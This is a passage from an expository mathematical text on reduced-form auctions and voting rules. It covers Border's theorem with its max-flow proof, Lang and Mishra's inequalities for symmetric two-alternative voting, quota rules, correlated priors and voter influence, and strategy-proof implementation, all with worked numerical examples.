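Sufficiency is the hard part. One proof, which Roughgarden sets out in full, turns the search for an auction into a problem about flow through pipes. One unit of probability has to travel from a source to a sink through three layers of pipes:

- A pipe runs from the source to each type profile. Its capacity is the probability of the profile.
- Pipes of unlimited capacity run from each profile to a node for each bidder with their type in that profile, such as "bidder 1, high", and to a node for "no sale".
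- A pipe runs from each bidder-and-type node to the sink, with capacity Pr(t_i) × Q_i(t_i). The pipe from "no sale" has the capacity that brings the total to 1.

If the whole unit flows through the network, the flow describes an auction with the required reduced form. At each profile, bidder i wins with probability equal to the share of that profile's probability that flows to i.

By the max-flow/min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity that must be removed to separate the source from the sink. So it is enough to show that every such cut removes a capacity of at least 1. A cut that closes all the source pipes removes exactly 1. Any other cut leaves some profiles open. Probability can flow from an open profile to each of its bidder-and-type nodes and to "no sale", so the cut must close the pipes from those nodes to the sink.

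Call a type distinguished if it occurs in no open profile. The cut closes the source pipe of every profile that contains a distinguished type, and the total capacity of these pipes is the right side of Border's inequality. The cut also closes the sink pipe of every other type, which removes a capacity of at least 1 minus the left side. If the inequality holds, the total capacity of the closed pipes is therefore at least 1.

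In the example with two bidders, each of the four profiles supplies 0.25. For the pair (0.75, 0.25), the three profiles with a high bidder supply exactly the 0.75 that the high types need, and the profile with two low bidders supplies the 0.25 that the low types need. For (0.8, 0.1), closing the source pipes of the three profiles with a high bidder removes 0.75 of capacity, and closing the sink pipes for the low types and "no sale" removes 0.1 each. This blocks all flow by removing only 0.95 of capacity, so at least 0.05 of the probability can't get through.

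### Why weights of 0 and 1 are enough

In terms of the support function, each of Border's inequalities gives one point to the outcome "bidder i wins" if bidder i has a distinguished type, and no points otherwise. A general test could use any weights. To see why the others add nothing, suppose that in the same example a win earns 3 points if the winner is high and 1 point if the winner is low. No auction can expect more points than one that always picks the bidder with the higher score, which gives

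3Q(H) + Q(L) ≤ 3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 5/2.

But the best available score is 1, plus 2 if at least one bidder is high. The inequality is therefore the sum of Q(H) + Q(L) ≤ 1 and twice the inequality Q(H) ≤ 3/4.

The same slicing works for any positive weights. With the types ordered by weight, the weights can be cut into layers, each giving the same number of points to every type that reaches it. The highest score at a profile is the sum of the layers that at least one bidder reaches, and each layer contributes a positive multiple of one of Border's inequalities. Negative weights add no new constraints either. The seller can always keep the object for zero points, so raising a negative weight to zero leaves the limit unchanged and never lowers the weighted sum.

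Wang, in *Implementation of Reduced Form Auction for Asymmetric Bidders with Continuous Asymmetric Types*, uses a related argument to extend the theorem to infinitely many types. Wang constructs an auction that serves sets of types in order of their weight. At each step, Border's inequality holds with equality for the set of all types served so far.

### An object and a public decision

Border's inequalities do not carry over to voting, where one decision applies to everyone and two people can win at once. Suppose two voters are each independently an a-type with probability 1/2, and the rule always chooses a. Each voter then "wins" with probability 1 whatever their type. The probabilities that each voter is an a-type and wins add up to 1, but an a-type is present with probability only 3/4, so a rule that is possible violates the inequality.

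For two people whose types are independent and equally likely, one can compare the two problems directly. Read Q(H) and Q(L) for an object and Q(a) and Q(b), the chance of a for each type of voter, for a decision:

| Pair | One object, two bidders | One decision, two voters |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | impossible | always choose a |
| (3/4, 0) | sell only to a high bidder | impossible |
| (3/4, 1/4) | sell to a high bidder if there is one, otherwise to a low bidder | follow the voters if they agree, otherwise toss a coin |

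No voting rule can produce the pair (3/4, 0), for the same reason that none can produce the earlier pair (0.8, 0). If b-types never get a, an a-type can get it at most half the time. A seller, by contrast, can exclude low bidders without reducing a high bidder's chance of winning.

The consistency condition for votes does not apply to auctions. Bidders' average chances of winning can differ, because the seller can favour one bidder, but these chances can't add up to more than 1.

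Slicing the weights fails for a vote because the points of different voters add up, whereas in an auction only the highest score counts. With three voters and weights of 0 and 1 that are the same for every voter, the sharpest inequality, apart from the limits of 0 and 1 on each probability, is Q(a) − Q(b) ≤ 1/2. The pair (0.9, 0.45) satisfies it, but no rule produces this pair, because the weights 2 and −1 give 2 × 0.9 − 0.45 = 1.35, which is more than the limit of 5/4 found earlier.

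With two people and two alternatives, the problems do coincide. Let voter 1 receive an imaginary object when a wins, and voter 2 when b wins. Exactly one of them receives it, so Border's theorem applies. Take the impossible target in which a wins with probability 0.8 for a-types and 0.2 for b-types. Voter 1 as an a-type would get the object with probability 0.8, and so would voter 2 as a b-type. In Border's inequality for these two types, the left side is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8 and the right side is 3/4. The equations for two voters gave the same limit of 3/4. The relabelling doesn't work for three voters, because two alternatives can't represent three different winners.

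Lang (2023), in *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions*, describes the contrast between voters and bidders in terms of their beliefs. Voters hold beliefs about a common event, that alternative *a* wins. By a theorem of Robert Aumann, if two people share a prior and their beliefs about an event are common knowledge, those beliefs are equal. Bidders hold beliefs about different events, since each considers whether they themselves will win. If the object always goes to someone and these beliefs are common knowledge, they must add up to 1. Beliefs about a common event can't be too negatively correlated, and beliefs about mutually exclusive events can't be too positively correlated.

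### Sharper descriptions

Border's theorem has one inequality for each way to choose the distinguished types. Ten bidders with five types each have 50 combinations of bidder and type, which gives 2^50 inequalities, about a million billion. Roughgarden notes that an efficient algorithm can still find a violated inequality whenever there is one.

When the auction treats bidders alike, a much shorter list of inequalities is enough. Suppose that types are continuous and replace each type by its rank t, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Among sets of types with the same probability, the right side of Border's inequality is the same, and the left side is largest for the types that win most often. If higher types win more often, only the sets above a cutoff matter. With n bidders, the condition is that for every cutoff q

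∫ from q to 1 of Q(t) dt ≤ ∫ from q to 1 of t^(n−1) dt.

The function t^(n−1) is the chance that all the other bidders rank below t, so it is the reduced form of the auction that always sells to the highest type. If the object always sells, the two integrals are equal at q = 0, and t^(n−1) then **majorizes** Q. Informally, Q has the same average but is less spread out. In the high-low example with two bidders, the function is t itself, which averages 3/4 over the upper half of the ranks and 1/4 over the lower half. These are the winning probabilities of high and low bidders when the auction gives high bidders priority.

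Hart and Reny (2015), in *Implementation of Reduced Form Mechanisms*, expressed implementability in terms of second-order stochastic dominance, which compares how spread out two distributions are, and gave a simple proof of Matthews' conjecture. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021) described the extreme points of sets of monotone functions defined by majorization. For an auction that always sells, an extreme point equals t^(n−1) except on intervals of types that the seller pools, where it equals the average of t^(n−1) over the interval.

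Auctions that treat bidders differently need one cutoff per bidder, and hence an inequality for every combination of cutoffs. Andreyanov and colleagues reduce these to a test along a single curve, assuming independent, continuous types and winning probabilities that rise with type. The curve comes from finding the combination of cutoffs at which Border's inequality is tightest. Setting the derivative with respect to each cutoff to zero shows that a bidder's rank at the cutoff, multiplied by their winning probability there, must be the same for every bidder. As this product varies, the cutoffs trace out the curve.

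A reduced form is an extreme point exactly when Border's inequality holds with equality all along this curve. Each extreme point comes from only one allocation rule, which gives each bidder a score that depends on their type and awards the object to the bidder with the highest positive score. A 2025 characterisation by Yang and Yang had covered the case of two bidders.

An achievable reduced form may require the seller to toss coins. In *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025) show that a deterministic, strategy-proof auction cannot produce every reduced form that a randomised auction can, and they study which ones it can produce. Suppose that two bidders with continuous types should each win half the time, whatever their type. A coin toss does this. In a deterministic strategy-proof auction, a bidder who wins with one type also wins with any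 higher type against the same opponent. If bidder 1's chance of winning is the same for all types, then only bidder 2's type can affect whether bidder 1 wins. By the same reasoning, only bidder 1's type can affect whether bidder 2 wins. Because the object always sells, neither type can matter, so one bidder must win every time instead of half the time.

Dropping strategy-proofness removes the obstacle. Suppose bidder 1 wins when the fractional part of the sum of the two ranks is below 1/2. Each type of each bidder then wins half the time, so on average no bidder gains by misreporting. Liu and colleagues give an exact condition, similar to Border's theorem, for two bidders whose winning probabilities rise strictly with type. For three bidders, they give one only when the winning probabilities do not depend on type.

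## Any number of interchangeable voters: an exact and short description

The eight-sided figure for three voters generalizes to any number of voters. Lang and Mishra prove that when n voters choose between two alternatives, 2(n + 1) inequalities describe the achievable set exactly. That is 22 inequalities for a committee of ten and 2,002 for an electorate of a thousand. The result assumes an exchangeable prior and a symmetric rule, meaning one that treats all voters alike, but it does not assume independent types.

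### Counting voters instead of profiles

Let B(k) be the probability that exactly k of the n voters are a-types, and let π be the probability that any given voter is an a-type. The expected number of a-types is nπ, so Σ k B(k) = nπ. A symmetric rule is a list of numbers q(0), q(1), …, q(n), where q(k) is the probability that a wins when there are k a-types.

For three voters, the formulas for Q(a) and Q(b) came from listing the possible types of the other two. With n voters it is easier to count people. Consider the expected number of a-types who see a win. When k voters are a-types, all k of them see a win with probability q(k), which makes the expected number Σ k q(k)B(k). But each of the n voters is an a-type with probability π, and an a-type sees a win with probability Q(a), so the same number is also nπQ(a). Hence

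Q(a) = Σ k q(k)B(k) / (nπ).

The other n − k voters are b-types, who are disappointed when a wins. Counting them in the same way gives

Q(b) = Σ (n − k) q(k)B(k) / (n(1 − π)).

Both sums run over k from 0 to n. With three voters whose types are independent and equally likely to be either of the two, B is (1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8) and nπ is 3/2. The formulas then reduce to those for the three-voter case.

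### A project that costs j

Lang and Mishra derive their inequalities by treating a as a public project that costs j and b as doing nothing. Each a-type values the project at 1 and each b-type at 0. If k voters are a-types, building the project has a net benefit of k − j, so the expected net benefit of a rule q is Σ (k − j) q(k)B(k).

The reduced form is enough to compute this number. Imagine that the voters split the cost equally, so that each pays j/n whenever the project goes ahead. An a-type then gains (n − j)/n and a b-type loses j/n. On average nπQ(a) a-types and n(1 − π)Q(b) b-types see the project built, so

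expected net benefit = (n − j)πQ(a) − j(1 − π)Q(b).

No rule can do better than to build exactly when k is at least j, and none can do worse than to build exactly when k is below j. For every whole number j from 0 to n, an achievable pair therefore satisfies

−Σ_{k≤j} (j − k)B(k) ≤ (n − j)πQ(a) − j(1 − π)Q(b) ≤ Σ_{k≥j} (k − j)B(k).

These are the 2(n + 1) inequalities. The case j = 0, a free project, requires Q(a) to lie between 0 and 1, and j = n requires the same of Q(b). The remaining 2(n − 1) inequalities exclude parts of the unit square. The cost is used only to generate the inequalities, which do not depend on the voters' real utilities.

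When types are independent and equally likely, the target (0.7, 0.3) is achievable with three voters but not with five. Suppose a project costs 2 and is worth 1 to each supporter. With five voters, the target implies an expected net benefit of 3 × 0.5 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. But the best rule yields a net benefit of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32, an average of 23/32, or about 0.72. Simple majority comes close to the target, with the reduced form (11/16, 5/16).

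### Why the corners are quota rules

To find the corners of the achievable set, give alternative a w points for each a-type and v points for each b-type, as in the general test, and look for the rule that maximises the expected points of the winner. When there are k a-types, a has a total of

kw + (n − k)v

points, against zero for b. A rule does best by choosing a wherever this total is positive and b wherever it is negative.

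Each additional a-type changes the total by the same amount, w − v, so the total changes sign at most once as k goes from 0 to n. If w is larger than v, the total can only go from negative to positive, so some qualified majority is a best rule. It chooses a at every count where the total is not negative. If w is smaller than v, the total can only go from positive to negative, and some qualified anti-majority is a best rule. If w equals v, the total has the same sign at every count and a constant rule is best. Every corner of the achievable set is the only best point for some choice of weights, so every corner comes from some quota rule.

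Conversely, every quota rule produces a corner if every count k has positive probability. For a majority rule with quota 4, choose weights that make the total negative at 3 and positive at 4. The best choice is then unique at every count, so any other rule gets fewer points.

There are n + 1 qualified majorities and n + 1 qualified anti-majorities, so the set has 2(n + 1) corners, as many as there are inequalities. There are many more symmetric rules that never randomise, 2^(n+1). With ten voters, there are 2,048 of these rules and 22 corners.

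The other rules produce mixtures of corners, as the odd-number rule did for three voters. In Lang and Mishra's four-voter example, if types are independent and equally likely, a rule that chooses b when exactly two voters are a-types and a otherwise has the reduced form (5/8, 5/8).

Every point of a polygon is a mixture of at most three of its corners, so every symmetric rule is reduced-form equivalent to a lottery over at most three quota rules. For example, with five voters and independent, equally likely types, letting a randomly chosen voter decide is reduced-form equivalent to using simple majority with probability 8/15 and each of the two constant rules with probability 7/30.

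### Why whole-number costs are enough

The inequalities are necessary, but they cover only projects whose cost is a whole number. The general test requires an inequality for every choice of weights.

The inequality holds when w and v are both positive because Q(a) and Q(b) are at most 1, and when both are negative because Q(a) and Q(b) are at least 0. Now let w be positive and v negative, and rescale them so that w − v = 1. Then a's total at count k is k − c, where c = −nv lies between 0 and n. These weights describe a project that costs c.

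Suppose the cost c is 2.5. The best rule builds when at least three voters are a-types. This rule is also a best rule at a cost of 3, and at a cost of 2, since building with exactly two a-types then brings a net benefit of zero. The best expected net benefit at 2.5 is therefore the average of the best at 2 and the best at 3. The left side of the inequality is linear in the cost, so its value at 2.5 is also the average of its values at 2 and 3. Any pair that satisfies the inequalities for 2 and 3 therefore satisfies the one for 2.5, and the same argument works for any fractional cost. Reversing the signs of w and v gives the lower limits, so the 2(n + 1) inequalities are sufficient.

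Lang and Mishra reach this conclusion differently, by showing that the region enclosed by the inequalities has the same corners as the achievable set, which makes the two identical. The main step is to prove that, except at the two constant rules, only inequalities for neighbouring costs can hold with equality at the same point. If a pair reached the upper limits for costs of 2 and 4, for example, its net benefit at a cost of 3 would be the average of those limits. The upper limit at 3 is lower than this average by B(3)/2, so the pair would violate it. The corner for a majority with quota j is the point where the upper limits for costs j − 1 and j meet.

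The weights here are whole numbers up to n, whereas those in Border's theorem are 0 or 1. The list is still short because the rule treats voters alike, an assumption that a later section drops.

### How the prior changes the set

The limits in the inequalities depend on the distribution B, so two groups with the same n and π can have very different achievable sets. Suppose three voters read the same news, and the probabilities of zero, one, two and three a-types are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Each voter is still an a-type with probability 1/2, but an a-type assigns probability 0.6 to both other voters being a-types, compared with 0.25 under independence.

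The upper limit for j = 1 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. After doubling, the inequality is

2Q(a) − Q(b) ≤ 1.6,

where independent types gave a limit of 5/4. The limit on Q(a) − 2Q(b) rises from 1/4 to 0.6. The pair (0.8, 0.2), which no rule can produce under independent types, gives 1.4 and 0.4 and satisfies both. By symmetry it also satisfies the other inequalities.

One rule that produces it chooses the alternative all three voters prefer when they agree and tosses a coin otherwise. An a-type gets a for certain when the other two are also a-types, and half the time otherwise, so Q(a) = 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. A b-type gets a only when the voters disagree and the coin picks a, so Q(b) = 0.4/2 = 0.2. If types are independent, the same rule has the reduced form (0.625, 0.375).

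The table compares four priors for three voters, all with π = 1/2.

| Chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 a-types | Majority rule (Q(a), Q(b)) | Share of the unit square that is achievable |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 (never unanimous) | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| 1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 (independent) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.63 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | (0.87, 0.13) | 0.89 |
| 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 (always unanimous) | (1, 0) | 1 |

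The set grows from row to row because the number of a-types becomes more spread out. Every limit in Lang and Mishra's inequalities is the expected value of max(k − j, 0) or max(j − k, 0), which are both convex functions of k. Moving probability from the middle counts to the outer ones without changing the average can therefore only raise these limits, which loosens the inequalities.

The first and last rows also show why the claim about corners requires every count to have positive probability. Under the first prior, unanimity never occurs, so a quota of three is the same as never choosing a, and the eight quota rules produce only four different corners. Under the last prior, voters never disagree, so the pair (1, 0) is achievable, because the argument against it relied on a profile with voters of both types.

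### The gap and the deciding vote

The difference Q(a) − Q(b) measures how much a voter's chance of getting a varies with their type. For independent types and a majority with quota j of at least 1, it has a simple meaning. An a-type gets a if at least j − 1 of the others are a-types, while a b-type gets a only if at least j of them are. The two cases differ exactly when the number of a-types among the others is j − 1, and then the voter's own vote decides the outcome. So

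Q(a) − Q(b) = C(n − 1, j − 1) π^(j−1) (1 − π)^(n−j),

where C(n − 1, j − 1) is the number of ways to choose j − 1 of the other n − 1 voters. An anti-majority has a gap of the same size with the opposite sign.

With π = 1/2 and simple majority, the gap is 1/2 for three voters and about 0.08 for 101. With 101 voters, an a-type gets a with probability 0.54 and a b-type with probability 0.46.

Lionel Penrose showed in 1946 that this chance of deciding the outcome is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, a result used in proposals for weighting countries' votes in the Council of the European Union. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (Grimmett, 2018) examines how much this result depends on votes being independent. It distinguishes "absolute influence", the chance that a vote is decisive, from "conditional influence", the gap Q(a) − Q(b). The two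 are equal when votes are independent but can differ widely otherwise.

In the correlated three-voter example, the gap under majority rule is 11/15, or about 0.73. A voter is decisive only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 4/15, or about 0.27. Most of the gap comes from the correlation between voters' types, since an a-type is likely to be among other a-types and to win without casting a decisive vote.

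Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, draw the same distinction, calling the gap "effect" and the chance of being decisive "influence". If all voters always vote alike and there are at least three of them, each has an effect of 1 and an influence of 0 under majority rule. Someone who always backs the favourite in the polls has a large effect even if the rule ignores their ballot, and someone who always backs the underdog has a negative one.

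For simple majority with an odd number of voters, and a prior that is symmetric across voters and across alternatives, Grimmett proves that the gap equals the expected margin of victory divided by the number of voters. When π = 1/2, the gap is a voter's chance of getting their way minus their chance of not getting it, so the voters' gaps add up to the expected number of satisfied voters minus the expected number of dissatisfied ones. Under majority rule, that difference is the expected margin. In the correlated example, the margin is 3 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, so the expected margin is 2.2 and the gap is 2.2/3 = 11/15, as before.

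The same sum shows that when π = 1/2, no rule has a larger average gap than majority rule, because at each profile the satisfied voters can outnumber the dissatisfied ones by at most the margin. In *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky allow arbitrary sets of signals and find that players' influence on the probability of a collective outcome is greatest when their signals are identically distributed and simple majority decides.

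### Large electorates with independent types

Lang and Mishra use the gap formula to find out what remains achievable as the electorate grows. They assume independent types and consider two ways of adding voters.

In one, π stays fixed. For any quota, the gap is the probability that exactly j − 1 of the other n − 1 voters are a-types. As n grows, the number of a-types spreads over more and more values, and even the most likely value becomes improbable. For π = 1/2 and simple majority, the gap is close to 0.8 divided by the square root of n − 1:

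| Voters | Gap under simple majority |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.080 |
| 1,001 | 0.025 |
| 10,001 | 0.008 |

Every symmetric rule is equivalent to a lottery over quota rules, so its gap is an average of their gaps and also shrinks to zero. The achievable set therefore shrinks toward the diagonal, where Q(a) = Q(b). A designer can still choose how likely a is to win overall, but can hardly make that chance depend on an individual voter's type.

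Lang and Mishra's conclusion that every achievable rule is strategy-proof in a large electorate of this kind is only approximately true. With 101 voters, minority rule has a gap of −0.08, so an a-type who votes for b raises the chance of a by eight percentage points. The gain from lying shrinks as the electorate grows, but under minority rule it never reaches zero.

The other way of adding voters keeps the expected number of a-types fixed at some value μ, so that π = μ/n falls as n grows. For example, a town might be deciding whether to build a wheelchair ramp at the library, where on average one resident wants it, however large the town. If the town builds the ramp whenever anyone asks for it, a resident who wants it is certain to get it. A resident who does not want it gets it only if somebody else asks. With 100 residents, the probability that somebody else asks is 1 − 0.99^99, or about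 0.63, so the gap between the two residents' probabilities of getting the ramp is about 0.37.

The gap does not vanish as the town grows. For a majority with quota j, it tends to

μ^(j−1) e^(−μ) / (j − 1)!,

which is the Poisson probability that exactly j − 1 other voters are a-types. The largest value over all quotas limits the gap of every symmetric rule in the long run. For μ = 1 it is 1/e, or about 0.37, and quotas of 1 and 2 both reach it. For μ = 10 it is about 0.13, whether the town has a thousand residents or a million.

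### Large electorates with correlated types

Lang and Mishra's proof that the gap vanishes for fixed π assumes independence. In a footnote, they conjecture that the gap also vanishes for infinite exchangeable priors, under which reordering the voters or adding more does not change the type probabilities of any finite group. Examples in Grimmett's paper show that the conjecture is false.

In these examples, chance first determines a common probability U, and each voter is then independently an a-type with probability U. U could represent the unknown mood of the electorate. If U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, every number of a-types is equally likely, and the gap under majority rule tends to 1/2 as the electorate grows. If U is 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, the gap tends to 1/3. With many voters, a almost certainly wins if U is 2/3 and loses if it is 1/3. An a-type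 assigns probability 2/3 to U being 2/3, and a b-type assigns it probability 1/3.

For 101 voters and majority rule, the gap and the chance of being decisive are:

| How types arise | Gap | Chance of casting the deciding vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, U always 1/2 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| U equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| U either 1/3 or 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.0002 |
| Everyone has the same type | 1 | 0 |

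The counting formulas show exactly when the conjecture fails. Subtracting one from the other gives

Q(a) − Q(b) = Σ (k − nπ) q(k)B(k) / (nπ(1 − π)).

The gap is largest for the rule that chooses a whenever the number of a-types exceeds its expected value nπ. As the electorate grows, the share of a-types, k/n, approaches U, so the largest gap tends to the average distance between U and π, divided by 2π(1 − π). When U is uniform, the average distance is 1/4 and the limit is 1/2. The limit is zero only if U always equals π, which makes the types independent. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, every infinite exchangeable prior for two types is equivalent to drawing U from some distribution and then making each voter an a-type independently with probability U, so independence is the only case in which the gap must vanish.

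By contrast, the chance of casting the deciding vote depends on how likely U is to be close to 1/2. When U is uniform, this chance is exactly 1/n. Toby Ord (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, gives a more general lower bound, based on the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning. It assumes that the distribution of vote shares has a single peak. Under that assumption, the chance of being decisive can't be much below 1/n if the election is not a foregone conclusion. The bound doesn't apply to the example in which U is either 1/3 or 2/3, because that distribution has two peaks, and the chance of a deciding vote there shrinks exponentially as n grows.

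Häggström and colleagues connect the difference between effect and influence to the puzzle of why people vote when one ballot almost never decides anything. They suggest that effects in real elections tend to stay large whatever the size of the society, and that a voter's effect may be more closely related than their influence to how satisfied they are with the process and how much they identify with the result.

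## Choosing a quota: optimising over probabilities instead of rules

A committee of five chooses between a and b. Each member is independently an a-type with probability 0.6, so on average there are 3 a-types and 2 b-types. Under simple majority, about 2.46 a-types and only 1.05 b-types get their way on average. A designer who wants neither side to do badly might raise the quota for a, but must decide by how much. Lang and Mishra solve this problem by searching the achievable set instead of the rules. They look for the rule that maximises the smaller of the two expected numbers of satisfied voters. They call it the ex ante Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. They consider only strategy-proof rules, so they first find which part of the achievable set those rules can produce.

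### Which probabilities a strategy-proof rule can produce

A symmetric rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone, meaning that q(k), the probability that the rule chooses a when k voters report a, never falls as k rises. If m of the other voters report a, a voter gets a with probability q(m + 1) by reporting a and q(m) by reporting b. If q(m + 1) were smaller than q(m), a voter who prefers a and knew the other votes would want to report b.

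Lang and Mishra prove that an achievable pair comes from some monotone symmetric rule if and only if

Q(a) ≥ Q(b).

The result holds for every exchangeable prior, including those with correlated types. One direction follows from the formula for the gap in the previous section. The sum in that formula, Σ (k − nπ) q(k)B(k), is the covariance between the number of a-types and the probability that a wins. Under a monotone rule, that probability never falls as the number of a-types rises, so the covariance cannot be negative. A monotone rule therefore never gives b-types a higher chance of getting a than it gives a-types.

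For the converse, we cut the polygon of achievable pairs along the diagonal, where Q(a) = Q(b). The diagonal joins two existing corners, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the cut creates no new ones. The corners of the lower piece are the n + 1 qualified majorities and the rule that always chooses b. Every point in this piece is a mixture of those rules. Since the rules are all monotone, so are their mixtures.

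The lower piece needs only n + 2 inequalities: the n + 1 upper limits on the net benefit of a project from the previous section, and Q(a) ≥ Q(b). For three voters, the eight-sided figure becomes a five-sided one.

Strategy-proof rules cannot achieve some goals. Suppose a designer thinks voters tend to be mistaken and so puts more weight on Q(b) than on Q(a). Minority rule might serve this designer well if voters were honest, but they would not vote honestly under it. No strategy-proof symmetric rule beats the better of the two constant rules, so the designer can do just as well by ignoring the votes.

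### Solving the committee's problem

The expected number of satisfied a-types is nπQ(a), which is 3Q(a) for the committee. The expected number of satisfied b-types is n(1 − π)(1 − Q(b)), or 2(1 − Q(b)) for the committee. The goal is to maximise the smaller of these two numbers.

Raising Q(a) and lowering Q(b) both help, so a best point lies on the lower right boundary of the achievable set. The corners there are the qualified majorities and "always b", and the points between neighbouring corners are mixtures of two neighbouring quotas. The requirement Q(a) ≥ Q(b) never gets in the way. For the committee, the corners are:

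| Rule | Q(a) | Q(b) | Satisfied a-types | Satisfied b-types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota 0 (always a) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Quota 1 | 1 | 0.974 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Quota 2 | 0.974 | 0.821 | 2.92 | 0.36 |
| Quota 3 (simple majority) | 0.821 | 0.475 | 2.46 | 1.05 |
| Quota 4 | 0.475 | 0.130 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| Quota 5 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.39 | 2 |
| Always b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The a-types do better at quota 3 and the b-types at quota 4, so mixing the two quotas can equalise their expected numbers of satisfied voters. If the committee uses quota 3 with probability α and quota 4 otherwise, these numbers are 1.4256 + 1.0368α for the a-types and 1.7408 − 0.6912α for the b-types. They are equal at α = 0.3152/1.728 ≈ 0.18, so the solution is quota 3 with probability 0.18 and quota 4 with probability 0.82. This gives Q(a) = 0.538 and Q(b) = 0.193, with an expected 1.61 satisfied voters on each side.

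One of the inequalities confirms that no rule does better. For a project that costs 3, the inequality is Q(a) − Q(b) ≤ 0.3456. Equivalently, a third of the number of satisfied voters on the a-side plus half of the number on the b-side is at most 1.3456. If both numbers were above 1.6147, this sum would exceed 1.3456. The inequality also applies to rules that are not strategy-proof, so requiring strategy-proofness does not worsen the best achievable result in this problem.

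The committee can hold the lottery after the vote. It chooses a if a gets four or five votes, chooses b if a gets two or fewer, and chooses a with probability 0.18 if a gets exactly three. As Lang and Mishra point out, Azrieli and Kim (2014) allow a qualified majority to randomise in this way when the count equals the quota. Azrieli and Kim showed, for independent types, that a qualified majority maximises total expected utility among symmetric BIC rules. Total expected utility is linear in the interim probabilities, but the smaller of the two sides' expected numbers of satisfied voters is not, which is why the optimum here lies on a side and not at a corner. Without a lottery, the committee's best quota would be 4, and the worse-off side would expect 1.43 satisfied voters instead of 1.61.

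### What equal numbers imply

A shortcut gives the quota for any committee. When a wins with k supporters, the satisfied a-types outnumber the satisfied b-types by k. When b wins, the difference is k − n. The average difference is therefore nπ minus n times the probability that b wins, which is zero exactly when b wins with probability π. For the committee, b has to win with probability 0.6, although on average only 40% of voters want it.

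The quota is the largest j for which the probability of fewer than j a-types is at most π, mixed with j + 1 if that probability is below π. In the committee, fewer than three a-types occur with probability 0.317 and fewer than four with probability 0.663, so the rule must mix quotas of 3 and 4. In an electorate of 1,001 with the same π, the quota is about 605. Supporters of a are then almost certain to be in the majority, but b still wins 60% of the time, because small variations in the number of a-types around its average of about 601 decide the outcome.

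This is because the b-side is smaller, so it can match the a-side's number of successes only if each of its members has a better chance of success. In the committee, an a-type gets their way with probability 0.54 and a b-type with probability 0.81. A designer who cares about each type's chance of success would instead maximise the smaller of Q(a) and 1 − Q(b). From the same table, the best choice is quota 3 with probability 0.57 and quota 4 with probability 0.43, which gives each type a 0.67 probability of success.

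The criterion has a more extreme consequence when support for a is stronger. Let π be 0.8, so that the committee expects four a-types and one b-type. The smaller of the expected numbers of satisfied a-types and b-types can then never exceed 1. The rule that requires all five votes for a reaches this limit because no b-type ever loses, but it gives one b-type a veto over four colleagues. On average 2.6 members get their way, compared with 4.1 under simple majority. "Always b" also satisfies every b-type, but it fails the criterion because it leaves the a-types with nothing. Some mixtures of the two rules tie with quota 5 although they only hurt the a-types, so a designer needs a further principle to exclude them.

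### From honest on average to honest always

With independent types, Q(a) ≥ Q(b) is also the condition for a symmetric rule to be BIC. Every symmetric BIC rule for two alternatives therefore has the same reduced form as some strategy-proof rule, so requiring strategy-proofness instead of BIC rules out no interim probabilities.

For example, suppose three voters have independent, equally likely types, and a wins unless exactly one voter wants it. The reduced form is (3/4, 1/2), so the rule is BIC. It is not strategy-proof, because an a-type who knew that the other two were b-types would gain by reporting b. A rule that chooses a with probability 1/4, and otherwise follows a voter drawn at random, has the same reduced form. Under this second rule, no voter can gain by lying, whatever they know about the others.

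Symmetry is not essential. In *Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, Gutmann, Kemperman and colleagues (1991) studied functions with values between 0 and 1, averaged over all variables but one. They found that if these averages never fall as the remaining variable rises, then another such function has the same averages and never falls in any of its variables. Yang and Yang (2025) state the result for any number of variables in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*. In voting, the function is the voting rule and its averages are the interim probabilities.

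The difficulty in constructing a voting rule from interim probabilities is keeping the probability of choosing a between 0 and 1 at every profile. Multiplying the voters' interim probabilities together and rescaling the product to give the right averages can violate this constraint. With three voters and the reduced form of majority rule, it would choose a with probability 27/16 at the profile aaa.

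Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, extend the construction that does work. Among all rules with the required reduced form, they take the one whose probabilities have the smallest average square, and they show that this rule must be monotone. The argument is by contradiction. Suppose that for some votes of the others, voter 1 makes a less likely by being an a-type. On average voter 1 makes a at least as likely by being an a-type, so for some other combination of votes the effect must go the right way. In the three-voter example, the four profiles concerned are:

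| Profile | Chance of a before | Chance of a after |
|---|---|---|
| bbb | 1 | 0.9 |
| abb | 0 | 0.1 |
| bab | 0 | 0.1 |
| aab | 1 | 0.9 |

The adjustment moves 0.1 from bbb to abb and 0.1 from aab to bab. Voter 1 as an a-type gains 0.1 at abb and loses 0.1 at aab, and as a b-type loses 0.1 at bbb and gains 0.1 at bab. The changes also cancel for the other two voters, so the reduced form stays the same. But the squares of the four probabilities now add up to 1.64 instead of 2. A rule that is not monotone always allows such an adjustment, so it cannot have the smallest average square. In this example, the rule with the smallest average square is the one described above, which chooses a with probability 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 when it has zero, one, two or three supporters. If the types are not equally likely, the sizes of the transfers have to reflect the types' probabilities.

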